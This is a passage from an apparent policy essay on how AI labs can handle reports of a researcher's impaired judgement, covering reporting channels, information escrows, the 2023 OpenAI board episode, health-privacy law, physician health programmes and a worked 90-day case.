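| Ombuds | Only the ombuds | Advice, and further steps if the visitor agrees | Someone unsure what they have seen | The lab never learns of a real danger |
| Trained peer supporter | Only the supporter | A conversation and perhaps a referral for treatment | The struggling researcher, or a close friend | The supporter misses a serious illness |
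| Board committee | A few directors | An inquiry that executives don't control | Someone reporting an executive | Part-time directors act too late, or too fast |

A manager is usually the best person to receive a mild concern about a researcher's judgement, because no other route can reduce the researcher's workload the same day. But a lab should also name a second manager, from a different reporting line, for each team.

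An outside hotline mainly provides distance from the company and a record that a manager cannot quietly delete, which is less than people often expect. The operator writes down the account and forwards it, but seldom knows enough about machine learning to ask why a skipped review matters, and cannot pause anyone's access. At the labs with published policies, someone inside the company or on its board still makes the decision.

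### Ombuds, and requests that name nobody

The title "ombudsman" covers several jobs. A classical ombudsman investigates citizens' complaints against a government. The International Ombuds Association (IOA) writes its standards for *organisational* ombuds, who work inside a company or university, listen in confidence and do not investigate. Telling an organisational ombuds does not count as telling the employer, so a person can discuss a concern without starting a formal process.

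An ombuds can also get a problem fixed without identifying anyone, using an approach that Rowe (2023) describes in *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful*. In the invented case, the ombuds might suggest that the lab check every training run from the past quarter for missing reviews. The check would find the researcher's two lapses, and probably a few by other people, and nobody would need to know who had asked for it. This works for conduct that leaves records, but it does much less for the teammate whose objections the researcher dismisses, because people who need a general reminder to listen to colleagues rarely heed it.

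Confidentiality has an exception for imminent serious harm. Rowe (2011), in *What Happens to Confidentiality if the Visitor Refuses to Report Unacceptable Behavior?*, says an ombuds should seek advice if there is time, and be prepared to break confidence if that is the only way to prevent the harm. Rowe adds that the information can usually reach the right people without a breach. For example, the visitor may agree to let the ombuds pass on the facts without a name.

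If all three teammates visited the same ombuds, only the ombuds would have heard all three accounts, and he or she would not be free to tell any of them about the others. The ombuds could encourage each to report, or propose the general check. A lab that relies on an ombuds therefore accepts that some patterns will be known only to the ombuds.

### Offering help or limited immunity

Airlines have tried to make reporting less threatening by attaching help to it. In the United States, the HIMS programme has helped pilots with alcohol and drug problems since the 1970s. Trained volunteer pilots can approach a colleague whom others are worried about and steer them into treatment, and the colleague can then return to flying under medical monitoring. By the programme's own count, several thousand pilots have returned this way. The count leaves out pilots whom nobody approached, and it doesn't show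 how many would have recovered anyway. HIMS has leverage that a lab lacks, because a pilot who refuses help can lose the medical certificate needed to fly. A lab can make access to model weights depend on recovery, but the researcher may take a job elsewhere.

The support programmes that European airlines have had to offer since the Germanwings crash cover a wider range of problems. A pilot can talk to a trained fellow pilot, who works with a mental health professional and can refer the person to one. Few figures have been published on how many pilots use them. A similar programme would suit a lab because a worried teammate could say "talk to Priya, she's one of the peer supporters" without reporting anybody. Supporters need a written rule about which dangers they must pass on, and should not support people in their own team.

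Aviation also offers limited immunity. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme and asked NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

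A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA records a violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence, and it does not apply to pilots with a violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then detach the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it to the reporter.

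The system has received more than two million reports, so pilots do use it, though some surely file to get the immunity. The count doesn't measure how many accidents the reports prevented. Most reports describe the author's own mistakes or a hazard such as a confusing chart. Because NASA removes the names, nobody can use the system to ground an unfit pilot.

A lab could use the same arrangement for conduct that people report themselves. A researcher who reports within ten days that they skipped a review would not be disciplined for it, provided the omission was unintentional and nobody had tried to hide it. The lab would learn about exhaustion earlier, from the person who knows most about it. The immunity would cover only punishment, so the lab should still be free to move a tired researcher off a dangerous task.

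### How anonymous messaging works

In a typical two-way system, the reporter fills in a web form and receives a random case number and a password. The investigator posts questions to the case, and the reporter logs in later to answer them. Neither needs the other's email address. The conversation ends if the reporter loses the password or stops checking.

Even if the reporting system hides a reporter's name, other records can reveal it. A web server normally logs each visitor's internet address and browser type. A company laptop may record the sites its user opens, and some security software takes screenshots. Documents contain their creator's name, photographs can contain a location, and an exported chat log may show whose account exported it. A hotline operator can promise to discard its own logs, but that promise does not cover records kept by the employer's network and laptops.

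Reporters are safer using a personal device away from the office network, and should describe a document before attaching it. Timing can also expose them, since a report that arrives 20 minutes after a heated meeting probably came from someone who was there. Delay helps a little, but Ayres and Unkovic (2012) point out in *Information Escrows* that even if an intermediary waits a random time before notifying someone of a complaint, that person may suspect whoever they most recently wronged.

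Software cannot hide what a report's content reveals about its author. In a team of five, the subject of the report already knows that the author is probably one of four people. If the report mentions a design meeting that only two of them attended and a message that only one of those two received, the subject can identify the author. Each detail that only half of the remaining candidates could have known halves the pool, so two such details are enough to single out one person among four, and about 11 are enough among 2,000.

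The recipient can reduce this risk by finding a second source for each fact. If the review system's log shows the missing approvals, the investigator can ask the researcher about the log without mentioning a report. Before using a fact that only one person could have witnessed, the recipient needs to discuss with the reporter whether to use it.

### Anonymity or follow-up questions

Ayres and Unkovic quote a Yale University committee that declined in 2010 to recommend a website or hotline for anonymous complaints of sexual misconduct. The committee thought confidential reports were more useful to both the complainant and the university, and worried that inviting anonymous reports would discourage people from giving their names.

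Anonymity weakens reports about judgement more than reports about conduct. An investigator can check a report of copied weights against a log, whoever wrote it. But a report that a researcher "no longer listens" is of little use until somebody asks the reporter what he was like last year, which decisions suffered, and whether the reporter has just lost an argument with him. Anonymity also makes it hard to count witnesses, since two anonymous reports may come from one person.

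Some people will report only anonymously or not at all. The lab should accept anonymous reports, recommend confidential ones, and let an anonymous reporter add a name at any point. It could also appoint an intermediary between the reporter and the investigator. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that technical staff who dissent on safety in a hypothetical US government AI project have a surrogate to represent them, so that they stay anonymous while somebody works to resolve the concern. In a lab, such a surrogate could answer an investigator's questions the same day. NASA's method of questioning the reporter first and removing the name afterwards is another compromise, but a lab that may have to defend its decision in court can't always delete the name.

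### Information escrows

Each of the three teammates might report if they knew the others would. Ayres and Unkovic designed the *allegation escrow* to address this fear of being first, with sexual harassment at universities as their main example. A person deposits a complaint with an independent intermediary, which forwards it only once there are enough complaints about the same person, usually two, and then sends them all together. Until then, nobody who could act on the complaint sees it.

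A lone accuser is easier to discredit and retaliate against, so holding a report until a second person deposits a matching one reduces the risk. People are also often unsure whether what they experienced was wrong, and learning that somebody else objected can settle the doubt, which makes this approach well suited to judgement concerns. Because depositors don't know whether an earlier deposit exists, a matching one is unlikely to be a copy unless the two people have colluded.

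Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each victim has a 10% chance of complaining directly. They assumed that an escrow would attract 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent, but also 5% of those who would have complained directly.

| Number of people wronged by the same professor | Chance of an investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
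| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

So if the three teammates behaved like these simulated victims, the escrow would raise the chance of an inquiry by less than four percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of deposits went unmatched, and about 97% did when Ayres and Unkovic required three deposits instead of two. The escrow would slightly reduce investigations overall if 30% of the people who would have complained directly used it instead. If victims already had a 70% chance of complaining directly, the escrow would do harm even if only 5% of them switched.

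The model's inputs are guesses that Ayres and Unkovic collected by informally asking professors and students, and the model leaves out false complaints. It is therefore better evidence of when an escrow helps than of how much. In the model, an escrow helps when many people stay silent, several people have seen the same person's behaviour, and few people who would have reported directly switch to the escrow.

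Callisto, an American non-profit, put the idea into practice on two campuses in 2015. Students could write a time-stamped account of a sexual assault and have it sent to the university only if another student named the same perpetrator. In a later version, a match goes to a counsellor, who contacts each survivor separately and explains their options. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a design in which even the operator can't read an unmatched account.

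Their method, somewhat simplified, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The depositor enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number. The software uses this to derive two secret numbers, *a* and *k*, which are the same for everyone who names that person. Each depositor has a different number *x*, and the software uploads *x* and *y* = *ax* + *k*. The number *k* is the key to the depositor's encrypted details. Suppose *a* is 3 and *k* is 7. For a depositor whose *x* is 2, the software uploads 2 and 13. Many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't reveal the key. If a second depositor names the same person and has an *x* of 5, the software uploads 5 and 22. The slope *a* must then be (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The counsellor can now open both deposits. In a lab, the subject's work email address could serve as the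 identifier.

Waiting for a match is dangerous when the harm could happen soon. If an engineer deposits a report that a colleague is copying weights, and a second witness comes forward months later, the weights will already be gone. The operator of a sealed system can't notice the emergency because it can't read the report. Before accepting a report, the form should therefore ask whether it involves a threat, an attempt to remove weights or a disabled safeguard, and direct anyone who answers yes to an emergency contact. This will still miss urgent cases where the reporter misjudges the danger and answers no.

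Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a deposit into a direct complaint at any time, but not withdraw it for a year or two, to deter people from making deposits just to see whether somebody else has complained. A lab could also remind depositors each month that their report is still unread. The subject needs some protection too, because the escrow preserves the depositor's account while the subject's memory fades, and a researcher may have to explain a meeting from two years ago. Managers may also start to treat a lone direct report as too weak to bother with. That would be a serious loss, since even one report justified a private check in the earlier base-rate example.

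### When the subject runs the company

In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, took his concerns about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the company's three independent directors. He described this in a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the independent directors' request, he had compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

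The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. In the deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand accounts without checking some of them with the people involved.

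A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, security or finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders can't judge how the firm weighed the memo's allegations. The new board also announced an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024.

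Sutskever could reach the independent directors because he sat on the board with them. A junior researcher would have found this harder, and a lab needs a route that works for them too. To design one, the lab can imagine a report about the chief executive and list everyone who would see it. It can then remove other executives, because the chief executive can dismiss them, and any HR or compliance staff who answer to those executives.

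Company lawyers are unsuitable recipients for a report because they represent the company and may hear about its interests mainly from its chief executive. AIWI relays the National Whistleblower Center's advice that staff should generally avoid internal channels, particularly those run by a legal department. AIWI also notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report secret. Security staff are unsuitable because they can search the logs to identify the reporter, and a chief executive could present the search as a leak investigation.

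That leaves the independent directors, a lawyer they hire themselves, and a hotline operator under contract to them. The hotline form should have a field for the person being reported, so that the system can send the report to the right recipient automatically, without any employee seeing it. Once the directors know who is not involved, they can bring in the security or legal staff they may well need. They should hear from the person reported before they decide anything permanent, which OpenAI's directors did not do. If a founder controls enough votes to replace the directors, even this route may fail, and the reporter may have to go to a regulator.

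### Internal audit as a contact point

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the team could also receive whistleblowers' concerns. Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need their own source. A whistleblower may trust auditors more than other departments because auditors are independent of management. The whistleblower can also tell them sensitive details without sending secrets outside the company. Schuett relied on public information and found no sign that any frontier developer had such a team.

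Auditors are well placed to pursue a conduct concern discreetly. They routinely examine approval records, so nobody would ask why they were looking for missing reviews. However, they have no particular skill in judging whether somebody is unwell, and Schuett accepts that receiving such reports is not a typical part of their work. Senior managers can also influence them informally. If auditors ran the main channel, they would later have to assess their own work. It seems better to make them an additional contact and have compliance run the channel.

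### A minimum set of routes

| Need | Lab with about 60 staff | Lab with about 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday concerns | Manager, or a named second manager | The same |
| Confidential advice | An outside ombuds on a part-time contract | An ombuds office, plus trained peer supporters |
| Formal reports | One trained senior employee | Compliance, with internal audit as a second contact |
| Anonymous reports | Outside hotline with two-way messages | The same |
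| Reports about leaders | An independent director with a separate lawyer | A committee of independent directors with its own lawyer |
| Emergencies | One number that alerts two people | A security desk staffed day and night, with a second number that bypasses it |

The small lab hires an outside ombuds because everyone on its staff knows everyone else, and an adviser who eats lunch with the subject of a report will not seem neutral. It should tell staff plainly that anonymity is weak in a company of 60. Peer supporters would not seem neutral either, and an escrow would receive too few reports to find matches. If the lab has no independent director, it should appoint one before giving anyone access to dangerous models.

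A large lab has enough people for peer supporters to come from other teams, and enough reports to keep a compliance team in practice. It could try an escrow for milder concerns after the other routes are working, and should drop it if fewer people report directly. Hastings-Woodhouse offers CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence, as a useful model for the lab's emergency line. CRITIC was built to deliver a message to all its recipients at once, so no single person can hold it back. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

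More routes make it easier to speak up, but they also scatter the information. If one teammate tells the manager, another calls the hotline and a third writes to compliance, the lab could receive three reports and still repeat the failure of the Ivins case. One person in compliance should keep a restricted list of everyone reported through the manager, compliance or hotline routes, and a director should keep a separate list for senior leaders. Managers would add a name only when a concern goes beyond tiredness. Ombuds and peer supporters would add nobody without the visitor's consent, because people who expect to end up on a list will stop talking to them. The lab should show staff all the routes on one page, with a line under each saying who will read the report and what happens next.

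## Handling a report from receipt to closure

Each report should have one *case lead* who is responsible for it until it closes, whichever route it takes. In a large lab the case lead would work in compliance, while in a small one it could be the trained senior employee or an outside lawyer. The case lead makes sure that somebody investigates the report and reaches a decision on time, and that nobody learns more than they need to, but does not need to do the investigating or deciding.

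### The steps in order

The procedure below is a proposal that borrows from OpenAI's misconduct process and the Department of Energy's rules for people who work with nuclear explosives. Nobody appears to have tested it in an AI lab. Its time limits are mostly shorter than those in OpenAI's policy or EU law, because a researcher who can copy weights could do lasting harm within hours.

| Step | Decision | Who makes it | Time limit | Usual failure |
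|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Who is responsible for this report? | Compliance officer on duty | One working day | Nobody reads it |
| Check conflicts | Who must not handle it? | Case lead, or an independent director if it concerns an executive | Before anyone else sees it | A friend or co-author of the subject takes the case |
| Triage | What kinds of problem might this be, and how urgent are they? | Case lead | Two working days, or one hour in an emergency | The whole case goes to one department |
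| Take interim measures | What could the subject do that the lab can't undo? | A security manager and a research director from another team, jointly | Same day if weights are at risk, with a weekly review | The lab suspends the person or does nothing |
| Establish facts | What happened? | An investigator | Three weeks | The investigator looks only for evidence of guilt |
| Decide | What should change? | Two or three people who took no part in the inquiry | One week | The subject's manager decides alone |
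| Tell the reporter | What can they know without exposing the subject? | Case lead | Two working days after the decision, with an update by day 30 if there is none | Silence, or gossip |
| Close | Which records and restrictions should remain, and until when? | Case lead | One week after the decision | A temporary restriction stays in place |
| Check back | Has either person suffered, and has the problem returned? | Someone outside the inquiry | Days 60 and 90 | Nobody asks the subject |

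The case lead can begin the conflict check with the organisation chart and a list of recent co-authors, since consulting these does not reveal the report to anyone. After that, the case lead needs to ask the chosen investigator whether they are close to the subject or competing with them for a promotion.

The investigator should start with records, because every interview tells another person about the accusation. If the case seems to involve carelessness or exhaustion, the investigator should interview the subject next, since a good explanation may end the matter before any teammate hears of it. If it might involve theft, the investigator should secure the logs and speak to witnesses before interviewing the subject.

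### Sorting a report into strands

| Strand | Question | Who leads | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Did the person break a rule, and did they mean to? | Compliance or HR | No action, a reminder, a warning or dismissal |
| Health | Can the person do this job safely now? | HR, with an occupational physician if necessary | Rest, different duties, leave or treatment |
| Security | Could someone steal or damage something the lab can't recover? | Security | Restricted access, a search of the logs or a call to the police |
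| Technical disagreement | Is the work sound? | A senior researcher from another team | A review of the work, with no personnel record |

One case can belong to all four strands. In the invented case, the missing reviews are a disciplinary matter, the exhaustion is a health matter, and the access to weights is a security matter. The dismissed objections may be only a technical disagreement. The case lead should divide the report and give each specialist only the relevant part. The security team, for example, can check whether weights have been taken without knowing how the researcher has been sleeping.

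The case lead can recognise a technical disagreement by asking whether the reporter would still complain if the colleague had been equally stubborn in defence of the reporter's view. If not, the complaint is probably about the colleague's opinion. The work may still deserve another review, but nobody should open a file on the colleague.

The nuclear programme also handles security and medical concerns separately. Under the 2018 version of its rules, reproduced on the legal website Justia, a removal based on a security concern goes to the personnel security office, while one based on a medical concern requires a recommendation from a doctor or psychologist. A favourable result on security does not oblige the department to certify the person as reliable. A lab needs the same rule. Otherwise, investigators who find no theft could close the whole case and leave an exhausted researcher approving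 training runs.

### Limiting access without assigning blame

No AI lab appears to have published rules for limiting a researcher's access while it investigates a report. The nuclear programme's rules are detailed but blunt. According to the text on FindLaw, a supervisor who removes someone must stop them performing sensitive duties, deny them access to restricted areas even with an escort, and notify the responsible official within 24 hours. The person must receive written notice within five business days.

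Before it issues an emergency order, an Iowa licensing board must consider whether its information is reliable, whether the danger is continuing, whether the person could safely carry on with other activities, and whether monitoring or other interim safeguards would be enough (Iowa Legislature, 2025).

A lab can apply this test more finely than a nuclear site can, because software permissions are easier to divide than access to a building. The mildest measure is to require a second approver for the researcher's changes. The lab can also pause individual permissions, such as those for exporting weights or turning off monitoring, while the researcher continues other work. Paid leave is the heaviest measure, and colleagues will notice it. It makes sense if the researcher has made threats, might destroy evidence or plainly needs to rest. An attempt to remove weights calls for cutting off all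 access immediately.

These measures should be reversible and carry no blame because most people they affect may be fine. In the earlier worked example, a single report meant about a 20% chance that the researcher was seriously impaired. A lab that acted on every such report would restrict four unimpaired people for each impaired one. It could ask all five to work with a second approver for a fortnight, but it could not reasonably send them all home under suspicion. A harsh first response would also confirm the fear of excessive punishment that kept some doctors from reporting colleagues.

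Under the nuclear rules, temporary removal is not a finding that the person is unfit, and it does not in itself justify loss of pay or benefits. But the provisions on removal set no time limit, and a precaution that lasts for months will feel like a punishment. A lab should therefore require two people to renew each restriction every week and record their reasons. The researcher should also keep their job title and their place on any paper they have worked on.

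The lab can make restrictions less conspicuous by using them routinely. If everyone works with a second approver for a few weeks each year, and export permissions lapse whenever somebody goes on holiday, colleagues will learn little from seeing either restriction applied to someone.

The Energy Department also requires every removal to be based on behaviours or conditions listed in the regulation, so that nobody loses their duties for a reason they could not have known about. This principle is sound, and a lab should publish its grounds for restricting access before it needs to use them, though parts of the department's list are too vague to copy.

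### What a lab may ask about health

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what employers with 15 or more staff may ask any employee about their health, whether or not the employee has a disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the act, says in its *Questions and Answers* that an employer may ask about a disability or require a medical examination only when this is *job-related and consistent with business necessity*. Generally, the employer needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will leave the employee unable to perform the essential functions of the job or make them a *direct threat*. A direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm to someone's health or safety that the employer can't remove or sufficiently reduce through reasonable changes to the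 job.

For most concerns about a researcher's judgement, a lab could more easily rely on the essential functions test. Careless handling of weights might eventually endanger many people, but the lab would struggle to show that one tired researcher poses a significant risk to anyone's safety. It could more easily show that checking changes to a training run is essential to the job and that the researcher now misses errors they used to catch. It helps if the job description already includes this duty.

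A colleague's report can contribute to the evidence. The employer should consider how well the colleague knows the person, how serious the condition seems and how the colleague learned of it. CalChamber's *Medical Information from Third Parties*, advice from a Californian employers' association, adds the colleague's possible motives to these factors. It notes that California's own discrimination law does not specify whether employers can act on such information, but that it sets the same standard for examinations.

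An investigator can break these rules unintentionally, because asking a co-worker about someone's disability also counts as a disability-related inquiry. Asking a teammate "Is she on medication?" is therefore risky, whereas "Which of her decisions worried you?" is a question about work. The investigator may ask the researcher directly how they are and whether they can do their job.

If the researcher refuses to answer medical questions or see a doctor, the lab may still discipline them for poor performance as it would anyone else. This is a good reason to keep the medical and performance issues separate, since the lab can deal with missing reviews without knowing why they were missing.

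The ADA also prevents an AI lab from simply copying the nuclear programme's yearly medical assessments. The EEOC allows examinations that another federal law requires, but no such law covers AI researchers. Otherwise it permits periodic examinations only in very limited cases, for employees in jobs that affect public safety, such as police officers and airline pilots. A lab could argue that someone who guards dangerous model weights belongs in that group, but the argument appears untested. The EEOC's guidance also predates amendments that broadened the legal definition of disability in 2009, so a lab should take current legal advice before ordering any examination.

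The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires employers to keep medical information from employee examinations in separate, confidential files, though managers may be told about necessary restrictions and adjustments to the job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies the same confidentiality rule to voluntary health programmes. Medical information that an employee volunteers is also protected, with limited exceptions, according to the EEOC. If a researcher tells an investigator about a diagnosis, the investigator should keep it out of the case report and the personnel file.

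Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. One exception covers duties under employment law. Another covers occupational medicine, including assessments of whether an employee can work, provided that a professional bound by secrecy is responsible for the data. Explicit consent is a third exception, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Member states may add conditions, and the United Kingdom has kept very similar rules.

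Even a reporter's guess that "he's depressed" may count as health data, so a European lab has a legal reason to ask reporters to describe behaviour rather than offer a diagnosis. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also prohibits recipients from collecting personal data that is clearly irrelevant to a report, and requires them to promptly delete any they receive by accident.

### What a fitness-for-duty assessment can establish

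The EEOC's interpretive guidance, in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, permits fitness-for-duty examinations when an employer needs to determine whether someone can still do the essential functions of their job. The US Postal Service tells its managers in *Disabilities Inquiries and Medical Examinations* that requests for these examinations must meet the same standard as other medical inquiries.

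A qualified clinician can estimate whether a person can concentrate, stay awake and weigh evidence well enough for particular tasks, and can suggest restrictions and a date for reassessment. To do this, the clinician has to know what the job involves. The nuclear programme does not allow medical or psychological assessments until the employer has supplied a *job task analysis*, a written account of what the position requires. For a researcher with access to model weights, a lab could write a page covering how often the researcher approves training runs, whether they work alone at night and what happens if they miss an error.

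The assessment can't establish whether the researcher skipped a review, whether their technical opinions are right or whether they plan to steal anything. Its results also reflect how the person was doing on the day of the test. Somebody who has just slept well for a week may do well and then decline again under the same workload. A gifted researcher can score above average on a test of reasoning while performing far below their usual level, and few people have earlier results for comparison. No published study appears to show how well these assessments predict whether an AI researcher will work safely.

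Clinicians may also rely too much on what the person tells them, as Bruce Ivins's own doctor did. Employers can reduce this problem by choosing the examiner and supplying dated examples of the work that caused concern. The EEOC says an employer may choose the examiner when an employee may pose a direct threat, and that the examiner should have expertise in the employee's condition. If the employee's own doctor disagrees, the employer should weigh each doctor's expertise and information alongside its own observations.

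The clinician should give the lab one of four answers: fit, fit with stated restrictions, not fit at present, or unable to tell. The clinician should not share the diagnosis, since managers don't need it to arrange the work and may treat the person differently if they know it. In California, a clinician who examines someone at the employer's request and expense may generally describe the person's functional limitations, but may not disclose the medical cause unless the person authorises it.

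### Physician health programmes

Some professions offer treatment first and punish only those who refuse it or relapse dangerously. *The opioid‐impaired provider* traces the American programmes for doctors to a 1973 report by the American Medical Association, which described a "conspiracy of silence" around addiction in the profession and helped recast impairment as an illness. A doctor signs a contract to undergo treatment and typically five years of monitoring. In return, the programme takes no further action while the doctor complies.

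The most detailed results come from *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008), which followed 904 doctors with alcohol or drug problems who were admitted to 16 state programmes between 1995 and 2001. Most began with residential treatment, which lasted 72 days on average, and those who made good progress could return to supervised work after about six months. Random urine tests and unannounced workplace visits followed.

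Of the 904 doctors, 102 moved out of their programme's area, which left 802 with known outcomes. After five years, 631 (79%) were licensed and working, 87 had lost their licences and 30 had died, six by suicide. Among the 647 who completed the programme or had their monitoring extended, 81% never tested positive. The records included one case of harm to a patient, but less obvious harm would not have appeared in them.

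These results are good for addiction, but there are reasons to doubt how much the programmes contributed. The study had no comparison group. It covered the 16 programmes with suitable electronic records, which McLellan and colleagues concede may have been among the best funded or best led. The programmes' own staff collected the data under the researchers' supervision, and one of the four researchers worked for a state programme. Counting every doctor who moved away as a failure lowers the share still licensed and working to 70%. That is probably too pessimistic, because 78 of the 102 who moved had transferred to another state's programme, generally in good standing.

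The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder* (Geuijen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies and found that 72% of participants stayed abstinent and 77% were working at the end of follow-up. None of the studies was randomised or quasi-experimental. There were also signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished, especially for the figure on work. More than two-thirds of the studies did not explain how participants were diagnosed, and critics suspect that some doctors in these programmes never had a disorder, which would raise the success rate because they would pass every urine test.

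The other main criticism is coercion. In McLellan and colleagues' study, a licensing board, hospital or other body had formally ordered 55% of the doctors to take part. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the rest to join, with an implied threat of formal action. Geuijen and colleagues note that participation is more often voluntary in several European programmes, where 45% to 75% of participants refer themselves. The British programme has no formal links with regulators.

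The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *North Carolina Physicians Health Program* (2014) examined the programme after doctors complained of intimidation. Experts reviewed a sample of 110 of 1,140 case files and found enough evidence in each to support the referral for treatment. Yet abuse could have gone undetected. Doctors who disputed an evaluation could not see their records or attend the meeting that considered their complaint. The two directors who had made the initial assessment presented the complaint to a committee and then took part in its decision. Treatment centres that received the programme's referrals helped to fund its retreats, and the same centre could both evaluate a doctor and sell the treatment. An evaluation could cost about $4,500, and a 12-week course of treatment about $46,000. A 2018 follow-up by the same office found that the programme had taken appropriate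 corrective action.

Vague criteria add to the risk of coercion. Lawson and Boyd (2018), in *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?*, picked 25 warning signs at random from the websites of physician health programmes and turned them into questions for 199 people in full-time work. With narrow wording, 71% said at least one sign applied to them, and with broad wording 97% did. Irritability was the most common sign. The respondents were online volunteers, not doctors, and the survey doesn't show that any programme enrolled someone because of a single sign. But it suggests that a lab with a similar list could find a sign that applied to almost anyone it wanted to remove.

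A support-first scheme at a lab should therefore use separate clinicians for evaluation and treatment, pay for both, and let the researcher see the evidence. It should also offer a voluntary service that does not report to the people who control access, except when there is immediate danger. Urine tests can show whether a doctor is still drinking, but there is no such test for failing judgement. The closest substitute is to look at the researcher's work, such as by tracking how often a second approver sends their changes back.

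### Fairness to the subject

The lab should tell the subject about the report as soon as doing so would not let them remove model weights or destroy evidence. In most cases that means the day any restriction begins. The lab should explain which events are in question, how the subject's access has changed and when it will review that change, but not who reported them. European data protection law generally requires an organisation that obtains data about a person from someone else to tell that person within a month, though it allows exceptions where this would seriously damage an inquiry.

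Before anyone decides the case, the subject should see the evidence, with identifying details removed where possible, and have at least five working days to answer it. The people who decide should not include the reporter, the investigator or the subject's manager, and the subject should be able to object to anyone chosen to decide.

In the nuclear programme, someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask the manager who made the decision to reconsider it, or to request a hearing through a separate office. The hearing is much more valuable, since few managers like to overturn their own decisions. At a lab, a senior employee from another division could hear the appeal, or an outside lawyer if the decision could end someone's career. OpenAI promises a process that is fair to both complainants and subjects, but the steps it publishes do not include an appeal for the subject.

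Deleting records is harder, because the Ivins case shows how weak signals can add up. If a lab has shown that a report was wrong, it should remove the subject's name from the restricted list and delete the allegation as soon as the law allows. US employers must generally keep personnel records for a year, and longer if there is a legal claim, so at first the lab may only be able to seal the file. If the lab could not resolve the report, it could keep it for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and delete it if nothing further arrives. It should tell the subject when that period ends.

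### One case from day 0 to day 90

Suppose the researcher in the invented case is Ruth, who is senior and can approve training runs and export weights. Tom is the teammate who noticed the missing reviews.

On day 0, Tom reports to compliance that changes went into a training run on two dates without the required reviews. He adds that these lapses are new for Ruth, who has mentioned sleeping four hours a night. The case lead acknowledges the report that afternoon. The head of security has written two papers with Ruth, so a deputy takes over security's part of the case.

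**Day 1.** The deputy finds no unusual transfers of weights. The deputy and a research director from another team pause Ruth's export permission and add a second approver for her changes. The case lead tells her in person and in writing that the review log seems to have gaps, that nobody has reached any conclusion, and that her pay and role are unchanged. The lab can point to the log, so it doesn't need to mention Tom.

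**Days 2 to 8.** The investigator confirms that the two reviews are missing and finds that other people left four similar gaps. Ruth says she meant to get the approvals afterwards and forgot. When the investigator asks whether she can do her job safely at the moment, she says she isn't sure. The second approver sends back three of her seven changes because of errors she would normally have caught. At the weekly review, the deputy and the research director keep both restrictions.

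**Days 9 to 17.** The lab now has objective evidence that Ruth may be unable to perform an essential part of her job, and her answer suggests her health could be the reason. HR and the case lead take legal advice and arrange a fitness-for-duty assessment at the lab's expense. They give the clinician a description of her job and the three rejected changes. On day 17 the clinician reports that Ruth is not currently fit to approve training runs or work nights, but can do other work for shorter hours and should be reassessed in four weeks. HR passes only those restrictions to her manager.

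Between days 18 and 26, Ruth reads the investigator's findings and corrects a date. Two senior employees from other divisions then decide the case. They treat the missing reviews as unintentional and give her the same written reminder as the people responsible for the other four gaps. They follow the clinician's restrictions and keep her export permission paused until the next assessment. They also ask engineers to block any run that lacks two approvals.

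**Days 27 to 33.** The case lead tells Tom that the reviews were missing and that the lab has changed the approval system and taken other steps it can't discuss. Ruth does not appeal. The inquiry closes, and HR takes over managing the remaining restrictions.

**Days 45 to 90.** Ruth is judged fit at the second assessment and gets her permissions back the next day. For the first month, another researcher checks a sample of her approvals. On days 60 and 90, someone outside the inquiry speaks separately to Ruth and Tom. By day 90, Ruth's error rate is back to normal, and Tom reports no trouble at work.

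### The same report, mistaken

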